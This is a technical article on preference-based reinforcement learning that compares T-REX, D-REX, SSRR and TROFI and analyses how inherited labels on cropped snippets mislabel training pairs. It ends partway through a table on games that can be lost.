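# Short snippets or whole episodes: what to compare when learning a reward from preferences

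## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, from judgements that one piece of behaviour is better than another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function gives the agent a number at each moment for how well it is doing, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of this reward as it can. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) note in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* that writing this function often takes a lot of task-specific knowledge, because the designer has to consider several objectives at once and the choice of function affects how learning progresses as well as what the agent learns. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot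 that should scramble an egg. It is unclear which function of the robot's sensor readings captures a well-scrambled egg, and a robot trained on a rough approximation will often earn a high reward without scrambling the egg well.

A person who could never write a reward function can usually still watch two attempts and pick the better one. People also seem to find comparing easier than scoring. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) cites experiments in which relative judgements took less mental effort and varied less than absolute ones. Given enough comparisons, a program can infer a reward function that explains them. The judge could compare a second or two of behaviour or whole attempts, and the choice affects the amount of data, the accuracy of the labels and what the learned reward can represent.

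### The basic terms

At each time step the agent is in some state, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints or the last few frames of a video game. It takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which gives each available action a probability in each state. A trajectory is the resulting sequence of states, with or without the actions. An episode is a complete trajectory, from the start of the task to its end or time limit. A snippet, also called a segment, clip, fragment or partial trajectory, is a run of consecutive steps shorter than the episode.

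The sum of the rewards over an episode is its return, and the sum over a snippet is its partial return. Many papers discount rewards, shrinking later ones by a constant factor per step, but the usual formula for preferences does not. The reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a state (in some systems a state and an action) and outputs a number to use in place of a hand-written reward.

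### From a preference to a loss

Suppose a judge compares trajectories A and B. Write R(A) and R(B) for the sums of the rewards that the model gives to their steps. The Bradley–Terry model, which its two authors published in 1952 as a way of analysing paired comparisons, turns these sums into a probability that the judge prefers A:

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

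The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance that either is preferred, while differences of 1 and 3 give the one with the higher sum a 73% and 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

To train the reward model, a program adjusts it until these probabilities match the judge's answers. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison, with μ equal to 1 if the judge chose A, 0 if the judge chose B and ½ for a tie, it is

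loss = −[μ ln P(A ≻ B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B ≻ A)]

and the program minimises the total over all comparisons.

In this example, trajectories A and B have three steps each. The model currently gives the steps of A the rewards 0, 0 and 2, and the steps of B the rewards 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1, so P(A ≻ B) = 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If the judge chose A, the loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31. If the judge chose B, the loss is −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31, and training changes the model more.

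The gradient of the loss with respect to a single step's reward is the same for every step of a trajectory. When the judge chooses A, training pushes each of A's three rewards up and each of B's three down, all with a gradient of magnitude 0.27. A single comparison therefore doesn't identify A's last step as the one that earned the win. The model can learn that only from many comparisons, in which similar steps appear in different trajectories. This problem, called credit assignment, gets harder as trajectories get longer.

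The formula also doesn't determine the zero point of the reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every step changes no probability as long as A and B have equal length. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalize the model's output to zero mean before using it. When A is longer than B, the constant no longer cancels, and a model can then fit some preferences using length alone.

People sometimes make mistakes even when the gap in reward is large, where the formula makes the choice nearly certain. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random. More fundamentally, people may not judge by summed reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose regret instead, which measures how far behaviour falls short of what the best policy would achieve.

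### Training a policy on the learned reward

The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward model scores each step the agent takes. A standard algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the sum of these scores. The agent never sees the true reward, if one exists.

Christiano and colleagues use a loop in which the policy produces new behaviour, the judge compares pieces of it, and the reward model is refitted to the comparisons so far. All three steps run at the same time. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) fits the reward model once, to a fixed set of ranked demonstrations, and then trains the policy with no further judgements. This needs much less supervision, but nobody corrects the reward model once the policy starts doing things that weren't in the demonstrations.

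### How to tell whether the reward is any good

Researchers use three checks, which can give conflicting results. The easiest is accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is how often the model gives the higher summed reward to the piece that the judge preferred. This check needs no access to a true reward. It also ignores confidence, so a probability of 0.51 for the preferred piece counts as much as 0.99. Ignoring confidence can be an advantage. Bewley and colleagues, who learn rewards in the form of decision trees, found that choosing the trees' splits by this kind of count worked better than using the log loss, which took far more computation and tended to overfit.

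If the true reward is known, as in a video game with a score, a researcher can also plot predicted returns against true returns. Brown and colleagues did so for trajectories of widely varying quality, including some much better than anything in the training set. The predicted returns correlated well with the true returns in five of eight Atari games and less well in Pong, Q\*bert and Hero.

The remaining check is to train a policy on the learned reward and measure the true return it earns. This is the hardest of the three for the reward model to pass. Held-out accuracy and correlation test the model on trajectories that did not come from a policy trained on it. Training pushes the policy towards whatever the model rates highly, so if the model overrates some odd behaviour that the agent can reach, training will tend to find it. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected all their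 comparisons at the start. The model captured only part of the true reward, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

A policy's true return is still an imperfect measure of the reward model because it also depends on the reinforcement learning. The best example is Q\*bert, where predicted and true returns matched poorly, yet the policy averaged about 32,300 points against 800 for the best demonstration. The policy had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of the demonstrations. The Atari scores of Brown and colleagues are also the best of three training runs, so they somewhat overstate typical performance.

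Episode endings can corrupt this check as well. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning code, warns that episodes of variable length leak information about the reward. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, a reward model that has learned only to output a positive constant will still train the robot to stay upright. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings from their tasks for this reason.

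Correlation and true policy return can be computed only when the true reward is known, and the method is meant for situations where it isn't. Most of the evidence therefore comes from benchmarks, where the judge is often a program that prefers whichever piece has the higher true reward. Such a judge follows the summed-reward assumption perfectly. When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, they had no reward function to check against and could judge the result only by watching videos.

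### Two settings that share a name

"Learning from snippets" covers two different procedures. In the first, used in Brown and colleagues' T-REX, the judge ranks whole episodes. A program then crops snippets from two ranked episodes and gives the pair of snippets the same label as the pair of episodes. In the second, the judge watches the snippets themselves and compares them based only on what they show. Christiano and colleagues, for example, told their contractors to consider only events they saw in the clip and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation.

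If the rewards in the earlier example are the true ones and both trajectories are cropped to their first two steps, A's crop sums to 0 and B's to 1. The inherited label still marks A as better, which is wrong for the crops. A reward model with every step exactly right would give that label a probability of 0.27 and incur a loss of 1.31, so training would push it away from the true rewards. If the held-out pairs carried inherited labels too, the model would also be scored as wrong on a pair like this one. A judge who watched the two crops would correctly choose B, but a learner that saw only those crops could not find out that A's full trajectory is worth 2.

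The claim that snippets are worse than episodes therefore means different things in the two settings. When snippets inherit their labels from full episodes, it means that some of the labels are wrong. Cropping requires no extra judging, so it can still help if the additional training pairs make up for the noise. When people judge the snippets directly, the labels may be accurate but the question too narrow, and each additional snippet takes more of the judge's time. An experiment in which full episodes beat cropped ones under inherited labels is not evidence that people should watch longer videos.

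### From whole trajectories to clips and back

Much of the early work compared whole trajectories. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the agent gives one new demonstration per round and an expert ranks it against the best so far. The program summarises each demonstration by the share of time the agent spends in each of a set of sensor-and-motor states, and learns one weight per state. Because there was so little to learn, a couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on two small test problems, getting a car up a hill and a model of cancer treatment.

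Comparisons of snippets also date back to 2012, when Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had an expert assess "trajectory snippets not whole solutions" because they considered short demonstrations easier to judge. The expert, a program in their experiments, compared pairs of snippets that started from the same state. This makes the comparison fair but requires a simulator that can start from any chosen state.

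Christiano and colleagues dropped the common starting state and moved to clips of one to two seconds. Their reward models were neural networks, some of which took raw game images as input, and they asked for several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task. Later methods that learn from ranked demonstrations, such as T-REX, returned to ranking whole episodes but trained on snippets cropped from them. Whole-episode comparison also remains in use. Bewley and colleagues use it for simulated aircraft manoeuvres, and the review *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists preferences between trajectories as the most common kind and argues that experts can easily assess a full trajectory and its result. In *STAIR* (2025), Luan, Mu and colleagues showed labellers snippets of 20 steps to study how people compare different stages of a task.

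The duration of a step varies between tasks. The 300 steps that Wilson and colleagues use for a bicycle simulator last only a few seconds, while 25 steps of an Atari game last 1.7 seconds because the agent acts on every fourth frame.

| System | Setting | Length compared or trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole trajectories judged directly | Full demonstration |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Snippets judged directly | 10 steps; 300 for the bicycle |
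| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, simulated robots | Snippets judged directly | 15–60 steps (1.5 seconds) |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017, Atari | Snippets judged directly | 25 steps (1.7 seconds) |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019, simulated robots | Inherited labels | 50 steps out of 1,000 |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019, seven Atari games | Inherited labels | 50–100 observations |
| Brown and colleagues, 2019, Enduro | Whole episodes ranked | Nearly the full episode, with frames skipped |
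| Bewley and colleagues, 2022 | Whole episodes judged directly | Full episode |
| imitation, library default | Snippets judged directly | 100 steps |
| Luan and colleagues, 2025, study of human labellers | Snippets judged directly | 20 steps |

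## Cropping snippets from ranked episodes

T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) is the clearest example of inherited labels. Brown and colleagues published it in 2019, and later papers still use it as a baseline.

### T-REX step by step

1. Collect a few episodes of varying quality and rank them from worst to best. The judge can compare them in pairs or rate each one, since the method uses only the order.
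2. Draw two of the episodes at random.
3. Crop a snippet from each, both of the same length.
4. Run every observation in the two snippets through the reward network and add up the outputs for each snippet.
5. Put the two sums into the Bradley–Terry formula, label the snippet from the higher-ranked episode as the better one, and adjust the network to lower the loss.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 many times, then freezes the network and trains a policy on its output. For the Atari games, the snippet taken from the better episode in step 3 may not start earlier than the one from the worse episode.

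The network scores one observation at a time, so it has no information about the rest of the episode. It also doesn't need the demonstrator's actions. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the labels on cropped snippets are noisy and provide only weak supervision. They accept the noise because cropping lets them train an expressive neural network from very few rankings.

### Sixty million pairs from twelve episodes

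Twelve ranked episodes give 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs. An episode of 1,000 steps contains 951 snippets of 50 steps, one for each possible start, so each pair of episodes gives 951 × 951 = 904,401 pairs of snippets. All 66 pairs give almost 60 million. Brown and colleagues sampled only 5,000 pairs of snippets for the simulated robots and 6,000 for most of the Atari games.

These 60 million labels are far from independent. Snippets that start at steps 100 and 101 share 49 of their 50 states. Only 20 snippets fit into an episode without overlapping, so each pair of episodes gives 400 pairs of non-overlapping snippets, and even those 400 share one label. If the judge put the two episodes in the wrong order, the mistake carries over to all 904,401 of their snippet pairs. Cropping also adds no information about what the judge prefers, because every snippet label is copied from part of the ranking.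 A ranking of 12 episodes is one of about 479 million possible orders, so it contains at most 29 bits of information.

Cropping helps by ruling out reward functions that fit the ranking by accident. A neural network with thousands of weights can easily fit 66 comparisons of whole episodes, for example by giving a huge reward to one odd frame that occurs only in the best episode. After cropping, that frame is missing from about 95% of the best episode's snippets, so the network has to use other features to distinguish them. This favors features that recur throughout good episodes over rare events, which is a problem if the judge cared about a rare event.

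### How often the label is wrong

A simple model shows how often the inherited label disagrees with the true rewards in the snippets. Suppose that the reward at each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and that the better episode's mean is higher by 0.1 per step. Over L steps, the difference between the two sums has mean 0.1 × L and standard deviation √(2L). The snippet from the better episode therefore has the higher sum with probability

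Φ(0.1 × √(L/2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The gap grows in proportion to L and the noise only with its square root, so longer snippets agree with the label more often.

| Snippet length (steps) | Snippet order agrees with the label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 10 | 59% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 200 | 84% |
| 1,000 (whole episode) | 99% |

At 50 steps, nearly a third of the labels are wrong. The figures depend on the assumption that rewards at different steps are independent. If high rewards come in long streaks, a snippet holds fewer independent draws and more labels are wrong. If the reward rises and falls with each stride of a running robot, a snippet that covers several strides averages out the variation, and fewer labels are wrong.

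Rare rewards cause a different problem. Suppose that the better episode has one rewarded step in 1,000 and the worse episode has none. A step in the middle of the episode falls inside 50 of the 951 possible snippets, or about 5%. In the other 95% of pairs, both snippets have zero reward, yet the label still marks one as better. The labels are never reversed here, but the network has to fit most of its training data using something other than the reward. The problem is even worse if the reward comes on the last step, as in a task that gives a reward only on completion, because only one snippet in 951 contains that step.

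### What inherited labels teach

In a simplified case, we can derive exactly what the network learns from such labels. Brown and colleagues neither state nor test the result below in this form.

Take snippets of a single step and episodes of just two quality levels, better and worse. Let b(s) be the share of their steps that the better episodes spend in state s, and w(s) the share for the worse episodes. Each training pair consists of one state from a better episode and one from a worse episode. Suppose that a pair contains the states x and y. The chance that x came from the better episode is proportional to b(x)w(y), and the chance that y did is proportional to b(y)w(x). The label therefore favours x with probability

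b(x)w(y) / [b(x)w(y) + b(y)w(x)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))], where r(s) = ln[b(s)/w(s)].

The right-hand side is the Bradley–Terry formula with r in place of the reward. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. With enough data, a flexible enough network therefore learns the log ratio of how often better and worse episodes visit a state, plus an arbitrary constant. The true reward affects this result only by influencing which episodes count as better.

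Sometimes the log ratio is the true reward, rescaled and shifted by a constant. In the model with normally distributed rewards, let the state be the reward itself, x. The better episodes then draw x from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and the worse ones from a normal distribution with mean 0, so the log ratio is 0.1x − 0.005. The network would recover this even though 47% of the one-step labels are wrong, because the errors average out.

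In other cases the log ratio is misleading. In a shooting game where each shot loses 1 point and each hit earns 10, good players might fire on 20% of steps and bad players on 10%. Firing then gets a learned reward of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although its true reward is −1. The learned reward also doesn't depend on the size of the true reward. A state that takes up 2% of good episodes and 1% of bad ones gets 0.69 whether it is worth one point or a thousand, and a state that both groups visit equally often gets zero, however valuable it is.

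Longer snippets don't necessarily fix this. If the steps were independent draws within each quality level, the log ratios of the steps in a snippet would add up, and the same r would be the best fit at any length. Real steps depend on each other, and longer snippets let the network use some of that dependence. But when whole episodes are ranked by their true returns, the true reward puts every pair in the right order.

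Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) give a similar intuition in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, which introduced D-REX, a successor to T-REX. They suggest that features more common in worse trajectories probably lower the reward and features more common in better ones probably raise it. A feature equally common at all levels can be ignored, which matches a log ratio of zero.

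The derivation helps explain why cropping suits repetitive tasks such as running. A good run is fast nearly throughout, so almost any snippet shows what makes it good. High speeds are common in good runs and rare in bad ones, so the log ratio rises with speed, which is what the task rewards. In a maze or an adventure game, better episodes may differ from worse ones mainly in where the player spends time between a few important events. A policy trained on the log ratio would learn to visit the places that are more common in better episodes, whether or not anything worthwhile happens there.

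### T-REX on running robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each has to run forward as fast as it can without falling over. To produce demonstrations, they trained an agent on the true reward using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They saved the policy at regular intervals and recorded one episode of 1,000 steps from each saved policy. They then ranked the episodes by true return and gave T-REX only the worst ones, in sets of 9 to 40.

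The reward model was an ensemble of five networks, each trained on different random pairs of 50-step snippets. The agent received the ensemble's averaged output as reward, along with the simulator's usual hand-written penalty for using large forces. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward.

| Robot | Ranked episodes | Best demonstration (distance) | T-REX (distance) | PPO on the true reward (distance) |
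|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 199.1 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 15.9 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 15.9 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 182.2 |
| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, 36 pairwise preferences from nine poor episodes were enough to get within about 5% of the distance achieved with the true reward. Ant was the exception. With 40 ranked episodes, the policy travelled only about an eighth as far as the best demonstration, which Brown and colleagues link to a weaker correlation between predicted and true returns. Repetition makes cropping easier, but it isn't sufficient, since Ant is also a running task.

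T-REX also worked without anyone ranking the episodes. In one test, Brown and colleagues ordered the episodes by when the learning agent produced them, assuming that later ones were better. The results were comparable to those from the true ranking on most of the demonstration sets.

They also tested deliberate ranking errors on Hopper with the nine worst episodes, by repeatedly swapping neighbours in the ranking. Performance held up fairly well until about 15% of the pairs, roughly five of the 36, were in the wrong order. This is limited evidence, because it comes from one robot and swapping neighbours mostly confuses episodes of similar quality, where a mistake does the least harm. Cropping also adds errors on top of those in the ranking. Cropping errors can average out over many snippets, whereas a pair of episodes in the wrong order mislabels all its snippets consistently. On most games,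 rankings by people had a higher error rate than 15%.

### T-REX on Atari

For each Atari game, Brown and colleagues used 12 full episodes, again from a partly trained agent and ranked by true score. They cropped pairs of snippets 50 to 100 observations long and hid the score and number of lives from the network. For Enduro, a racing game, they had to compare nearly whole episodes. The table shows the other seven games. Its last column comes from the D-REX paper, in which Brown and colleagues trained the same kind of agent for the same 50 million frames on a constant reward of 1 per step.

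| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Constant reward of 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 69 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 624 |

T-REX beat its best demonstration in six of these seven games, often by a wide margin. But the constant reward, which contains no information about preferences, also beat that demonstration in five of the six games where it was tried. In many Atari games, an agent scores points just by staying alive. T-REX uses a function that keeps the network's output positive, so its agents also have a built-in incentive to survive.

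Comparing T-REX with the constant reward is therefore the better test. T-REX scores clearly higher in Breakout, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, slightly higher in Pong, and lower in Beam Rider. The two sets of scores come from separate experiments, each reporting the best of three training runs, so small differences mean little. The Seaquest result is good evidence that the network learned something specific to the game from the snippets, because an agent there can survive indefinitely by doing nothing, and one trained on the constant reward scored just 1 point.

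The T-REX policy scored no points in Hero, a game in which the player explores a maze, blows up walls, destroys enemies and rescues people. The best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues suggest poor extrapolation and the game's complexity as likely causes. They found a similar pattern with episodes played by novice humans, still ranked by true score. T-REX beat the best human episode in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman and 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge. Both of those games involve navigating mazes and pursuing several objectives.

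*SPLASH!* (2025), which extends this line of work to long tasks with several stages, suggests that different sections of such games are hard to compare. This fits the derivation. A snippet of climbing down a shaft and a snippet of blowing up a wall get opposite labels because of how the rest of each episode went, even though neither action is better in itself.

However, no experiment has shown that cropping caused the failure in Hero. Brown and colleagues do not report training on whole episodes of the game. They quote a score of 35,000 for an earlier system by Ibarz and colleagues, which combined demonstrations with 3,400 direct comparisons of clips. That system had much better demonstrations, the best worth 99,320 points, so its score isn't comparable with theirs. Still, its score shows that training on short clips doesn't make Hero impossible.

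These results, all from 2019, showed that a policy learned from a few ranked episodes could outperform the best of them. Later work mostly kept the cropping but changed where the ranking comes from, what the network predicts, or how the policy learns.

### D-REX: ranking by injected noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) ranks episodes without a judge. It trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations (behavioural cloning), then deliberately worsens the policy by making it take a random action with probability ε. It generates episodes at several values of ε, ranks those with less noise above those with more, and runs T-REX on the ranked episodes.

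Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels with five episodes each for the robots, and five levels with 20 episodes each for Atari. Both setups give 100 ranked episodes without any human judgements. The robot snippets were at most 50 steps long, with no minimum. The Atari snippets covered 50 to 200 frames, and the program kept every fourth frame.

A D-REX label is based on the policy that produced an episode, not on how well the episode went. A noisy policy can do well by chance, so some labels are wrong even before cropping. For the robots, the program discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3, which leaves 105 of the 190 possible pairs of levels. In the simple model of label errors, widening the gap between the episodes' means from 0.1 to 0.2 raises agreement at 50 steps from 69% to 84%, so discarding close pairs should help. Brown and colleagues report that it stabilised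 training.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in all nine tasks except Pong. The margins ranged from 11% on Seaquest (801 points against 720) to about 2,550% on Q\*bert (22,544 against 850), where the agent exploited a known loophole in the game. The next largest was 418%, on HalfCheetah. These scores are again the best of three training runs. The constant reward did worse than D-REX in every Atari game except Pong.

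Some of the learned reward networks also gave a small positive reward just for being alive, so the agent would sometimes sit at the start screen and collect it indefinitely. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four episodes in which the player does nothing and ranking them last. This is sensible, but it brings a little human judgement back into a method meant to work without it.

For the Atari games, D-REX held out 20% of its 40,000 snippet pairs to decide when to stop training. If the split is by pair, the held-out snippets come from the same 100 or so episodes as the training snippets and often overlap with them. A network can then do well on the held-out pairs by recognising particular episodes, a problem that splitting by episode avoids.

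This approach assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. Brown and colleagues found this roughly true on average in all nine of their tasks. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from demonstrators of mixed skill, argues that the assumption may not hold in more complex domains.

### SSRR: a number instead of a label

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, not their sizes. They consider three trajectories with increasing noise and hold the learned returns of the first and last fixed. The ranking loss is then lowest when the middle return is exactly halfway between them, so noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% give the same result as 0%, 50% and 100%. The argument assumes that each return can vary freely, whereas in a real network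 the trajectories share states and constrain each other, but the loss does ignore how far apart the noise levels are.

Their method, SSRR, estimates how much each level of noise lowers performance. It first learns a rough reward and a policy from the demonstrations, using a method that trains a network to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the policy's. It then adds noise to the policy, scores the resulting trajectories with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve σ(η) that gives the expected return at noise level η. Finally, it trains a new reward network by minimising the squared difference between the total reward the network predicts for a trajectory and σ(η) at that trajectory's noise level.

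SSRR crops snippets too, so it needs a target for each of them. It scales the trajectory's target by length:

target for a snippet = (snippet length / trajectory length) × σ(η).

If the curve gives 800 for a trajectory of 1,000 steps, a 50-step snippet gets a target of 40. This is the numerical equivalent of an inherited label, and it assumes that the return is spread evenly over the trajectory. If the trajectory instead has a single reward of 1, every 50-step snippet gets a target of 0.05, although about 95% of the snippets have a return of 0 and the rest have a return of 1. With one-step snippets, the network minimizes squared error by giving each state the average per-step target of the trajectories in which it appears, weighted by how often it appears in each. The network still learns which states tend to appear in good trajectories, but those states may not have caused the high returns.

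SSRR outperformed standard D-REX in the reported results. Its learned rewards correlated with the true reward at 0.94 on HalfCheetah, 0.94 on Hopper and 0.97 on Ant, compared with 0.85, −0.02 and 0.62 for D-REX. Policies trained on the SSRR rewards earned 76%, 110% and 81% more true reward than those trained with D-REX. The two methods differ in how they generate noisy trajectories as well as in their loss. Chen and colleagues report every combination of data and loss, which helps separate the two effects.

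| Data and loss | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-REX's data, ranking loss | 0.85 | −0.02 | 0.62 |
| D-REX's data, SSRR's regression | 0.88 | −0.05 | 0.65 |
| SSRR's data, ranking loss | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| SSRR's data, SSRR's regression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

On D-REX's data, the regression makes almost no difference. On Hopper, nearly all the improvement comes from the new data. Only Ant shows a large advantage for regression, and only with SSRR's data. Snippet length may also explain part of SSRR's gain, because longer snippets have more reliable labels. Chen and colleagues used snippets of 50 to 500 steps for SSRR but ran D-REX from its published code, and the D-REX paper gives a maximum of 50 steps for robots. The experiments don't isolate the effect of snippet length. For the policy results, the researchers also trained policies on whichever of five reward models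 correlated best with the true reward, which isn't possible when the true reward is unknown.

### TROFI: the same cropping with stored data

The cropping method has changed little. In *TROFI*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) use it for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour without acting in the environment during training. Most of the researchers work at the game company Electronic Arts, where there are many recordings of players but few reward functions. TROFI ranks some of the recorded episodes, crops snippets from random starting steps, trains a reward network exactly as T-REX does, and uses the network to assign a reward to every step in the dataset. An offline algorithm then learns a policy from the labelled dataset. As in most of this literature, a program ranked the episodes by their true returns.

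On 12 datasets of simulated running and hopping, TROFI's normalised scores add up to 1,017, against 992 for the same algorithm with the true reward. Sestini and colleagues argue that the learned reward can beat the true one by making future returns easier for the algorithm to estimate. But the total also takes the best result for each dataset from four versions, which ranked 100%, 50%, 10% or 5% of the episodes. Separately, these versions total 960, 987, 971 and 963, all slightly below the true reward. More usefully, the results show that the amount of ranking mattered little. For the Hopper datasets, 5% can mean just ten ranked episodes, or 45 pairs.

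Sestini and colleagues also moved 20% of the ranked episodes to the wrong positions. The score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell only from 92.5 to 90.0, which is consistent with T-REX's tolerance on Hopper. In a 3D city game, the same change lowered the score from 34.5 to 33.8. This small drop is weak evidence of tolerance, because copying the recorded behaviour also scores 33.8 and a constant reward scores 33.1.

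Cropping should suit repetitive tasks like those in the running datasets. TROFI's other benchmark, Adroit, in which a simulated hand uses a hammer, opens a door, moves an object and turns a pen, could have been a harder test. TROFI scored a total of 128 over 12 datasets there, while copying the recorded behaviour scored 707. But the offline algorithm also failed with the true reward, scoring 124, so we can't tell from these scores whether cropped snippets can teach a task with distinct stages.

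T-REX's ranking loss can fail even without cropping. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) constructs a problem with a single decision and a finite set of ranked data, and proves that every reward function that best fits the data under this loss leads to a suboptimal choice. Each episode has only one step, so there is nothing to crop and using whole episodes would not help. The proof also covers D-REX, which uses the same loss. This is one constructed example, so it doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice.

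## Choosing where each snippet starts

The simplest way to crop a pair of snippets from two ranked episodes is to draw the two start offsets at random, independently of each other. This uses every part of both episodes and allows all 904,401 snippet pairs counted earlier for two 1,000-step episodes. If both snippets had to start at the same step, there would be only 951 pairs.

Almost all of the extra pairs compare different moments. Two random starts are 317 steps apart on average, about a third of the episode, and the two snippets overlap in time in only about 10% of pairs. Many pairs will compare an early stretch of one episode with a late stretch of the other, when the situation may have changed.

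### A good beginning against a bad ending

Suppose a robot arm has 100 steps to slide a window open, and the true reward at each step is the fraction of the window that is open. In the good run the window opens steadily and is fully open at the last step, so the reward at step t is t/100. In the bad run the arm moves at half that speed, so the reward is t/200. The returns are 50.5 and 25.25.

If we now crop steps 11–20 from the good run and steps 81–90 from the bad one, the good run's snippet has a partial return of 1.55 and the bad run's has 4.28, because even the slow arm has the window nearly half open by then. The inherited label still marks the good run's snippet as better.

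Across all pairs of ten-step snippets from these two runs, 22% of the labels are wrong, and more data doesn't average the errors out. The good run spends half its time with the window less than half open, while the bad run spends all its time there, so the log ratio derived earlier is ln ½ at every position up to half open. A network trained on single steps would learn that a window more than half open is good, but wouldn't reward the arm for starting to open it.

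### T-REX's start-time rule

For the Atari games, Brown and colleagues crop a random snippet from the worse episode, then start the better episode's snippet at the same step or later. They say this rule probably helps because it removes pairs that compare a later part of a worse episode with an earlier part of a better one, and because it encourages rewards that increase as the player makes progress. They say the rule performed better than choosing snippets at random but publish no comparison, so the size of the gain is unknown. They don't mention the rule when describing the running-robot experiments.

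In the window example, all the labels that remain after applying the rule are correct, because whenever the good run's snippet starts no earlier than the bad run's, its window is at least twice as far open at each step.

But the rule also lets the network predict the label from time alone. Suppose the reward just counts steps, r(t) = ct with c positive. For two snippets of length L, the sums then differ by cL times the gap between their starts. Because the preferred snippet never starts earlier, this reward ranks every pair correctly except those with equal starts. With 50-step snippets from 1,000-step episodes, that is about 99% of pairs, even though the reward uses no information about which episode is better. With independent starts, it would be right only about half the time. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem if the program crops the held-out pairs by the same rule.

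The rule also changes which parts of the better episode the network is trained on. About 60% of the preferred snippets start in the last quarter of the possible range and only 3% in the first quarter, so few training pairs have a preferred snippet from early in the episode.

The network doesn't receive the step number, but it can often infer the time from the screen. Brown and colleagues found the frames with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Breakout, the highest-rated frame has many bricks destroyed and the lowest-rated has none destroyed. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated frame has no aliens left and the lowest-rated is the start of the game. This fits a reward that tracks progress, but also one that tracks time, since progress increases with time in these games. The network had at least generalised beyond its training data, because no demonstration cleared all the aliens.

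The open-source library DI-engine keeps the rule in its version of T-REX, on the grounds that later states are usually better than earlier ones, according to its documentation. By default it trains on the original episodes as well as the snippets. This should help a little, because a reward that depends only on elapsed time gives the same total to any two whole episodes of equal length.

### Games that can be lost

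The assumption that later is better fails when the agent's position can get worse during an episode. *SPLASH!* makes this objection to D-REX, which uses the same rule on episodes ranked by injected noise. Two very noisy policies may both lose a game, one more heavily than the other. The rule can then rank the end of the narrower loss above the start of the heavier one, even though the score may still have been level at that start.

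Suppose run A loses 0–2, run B loses 0–3, and the true reward at each moment is the difference in score. If we take one snippet from the opening of each run and one from the ending, there are four possible comparisons between a snippet from A and a snippet from B. The snippet from A is always labeled as preferred because A is the better run.

| Comparison | Does the rule allow it? | Is the label right? |
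|---|---|---|
| Opening of A (0–0) beats opening of B (0–0) | Yes | Really a tie |
| Ending of A (0–2) beats opening of B (0–0) | Yes | No |
| Ending of A (0–2) beats ending of B (0–3) | Yes | Yes |
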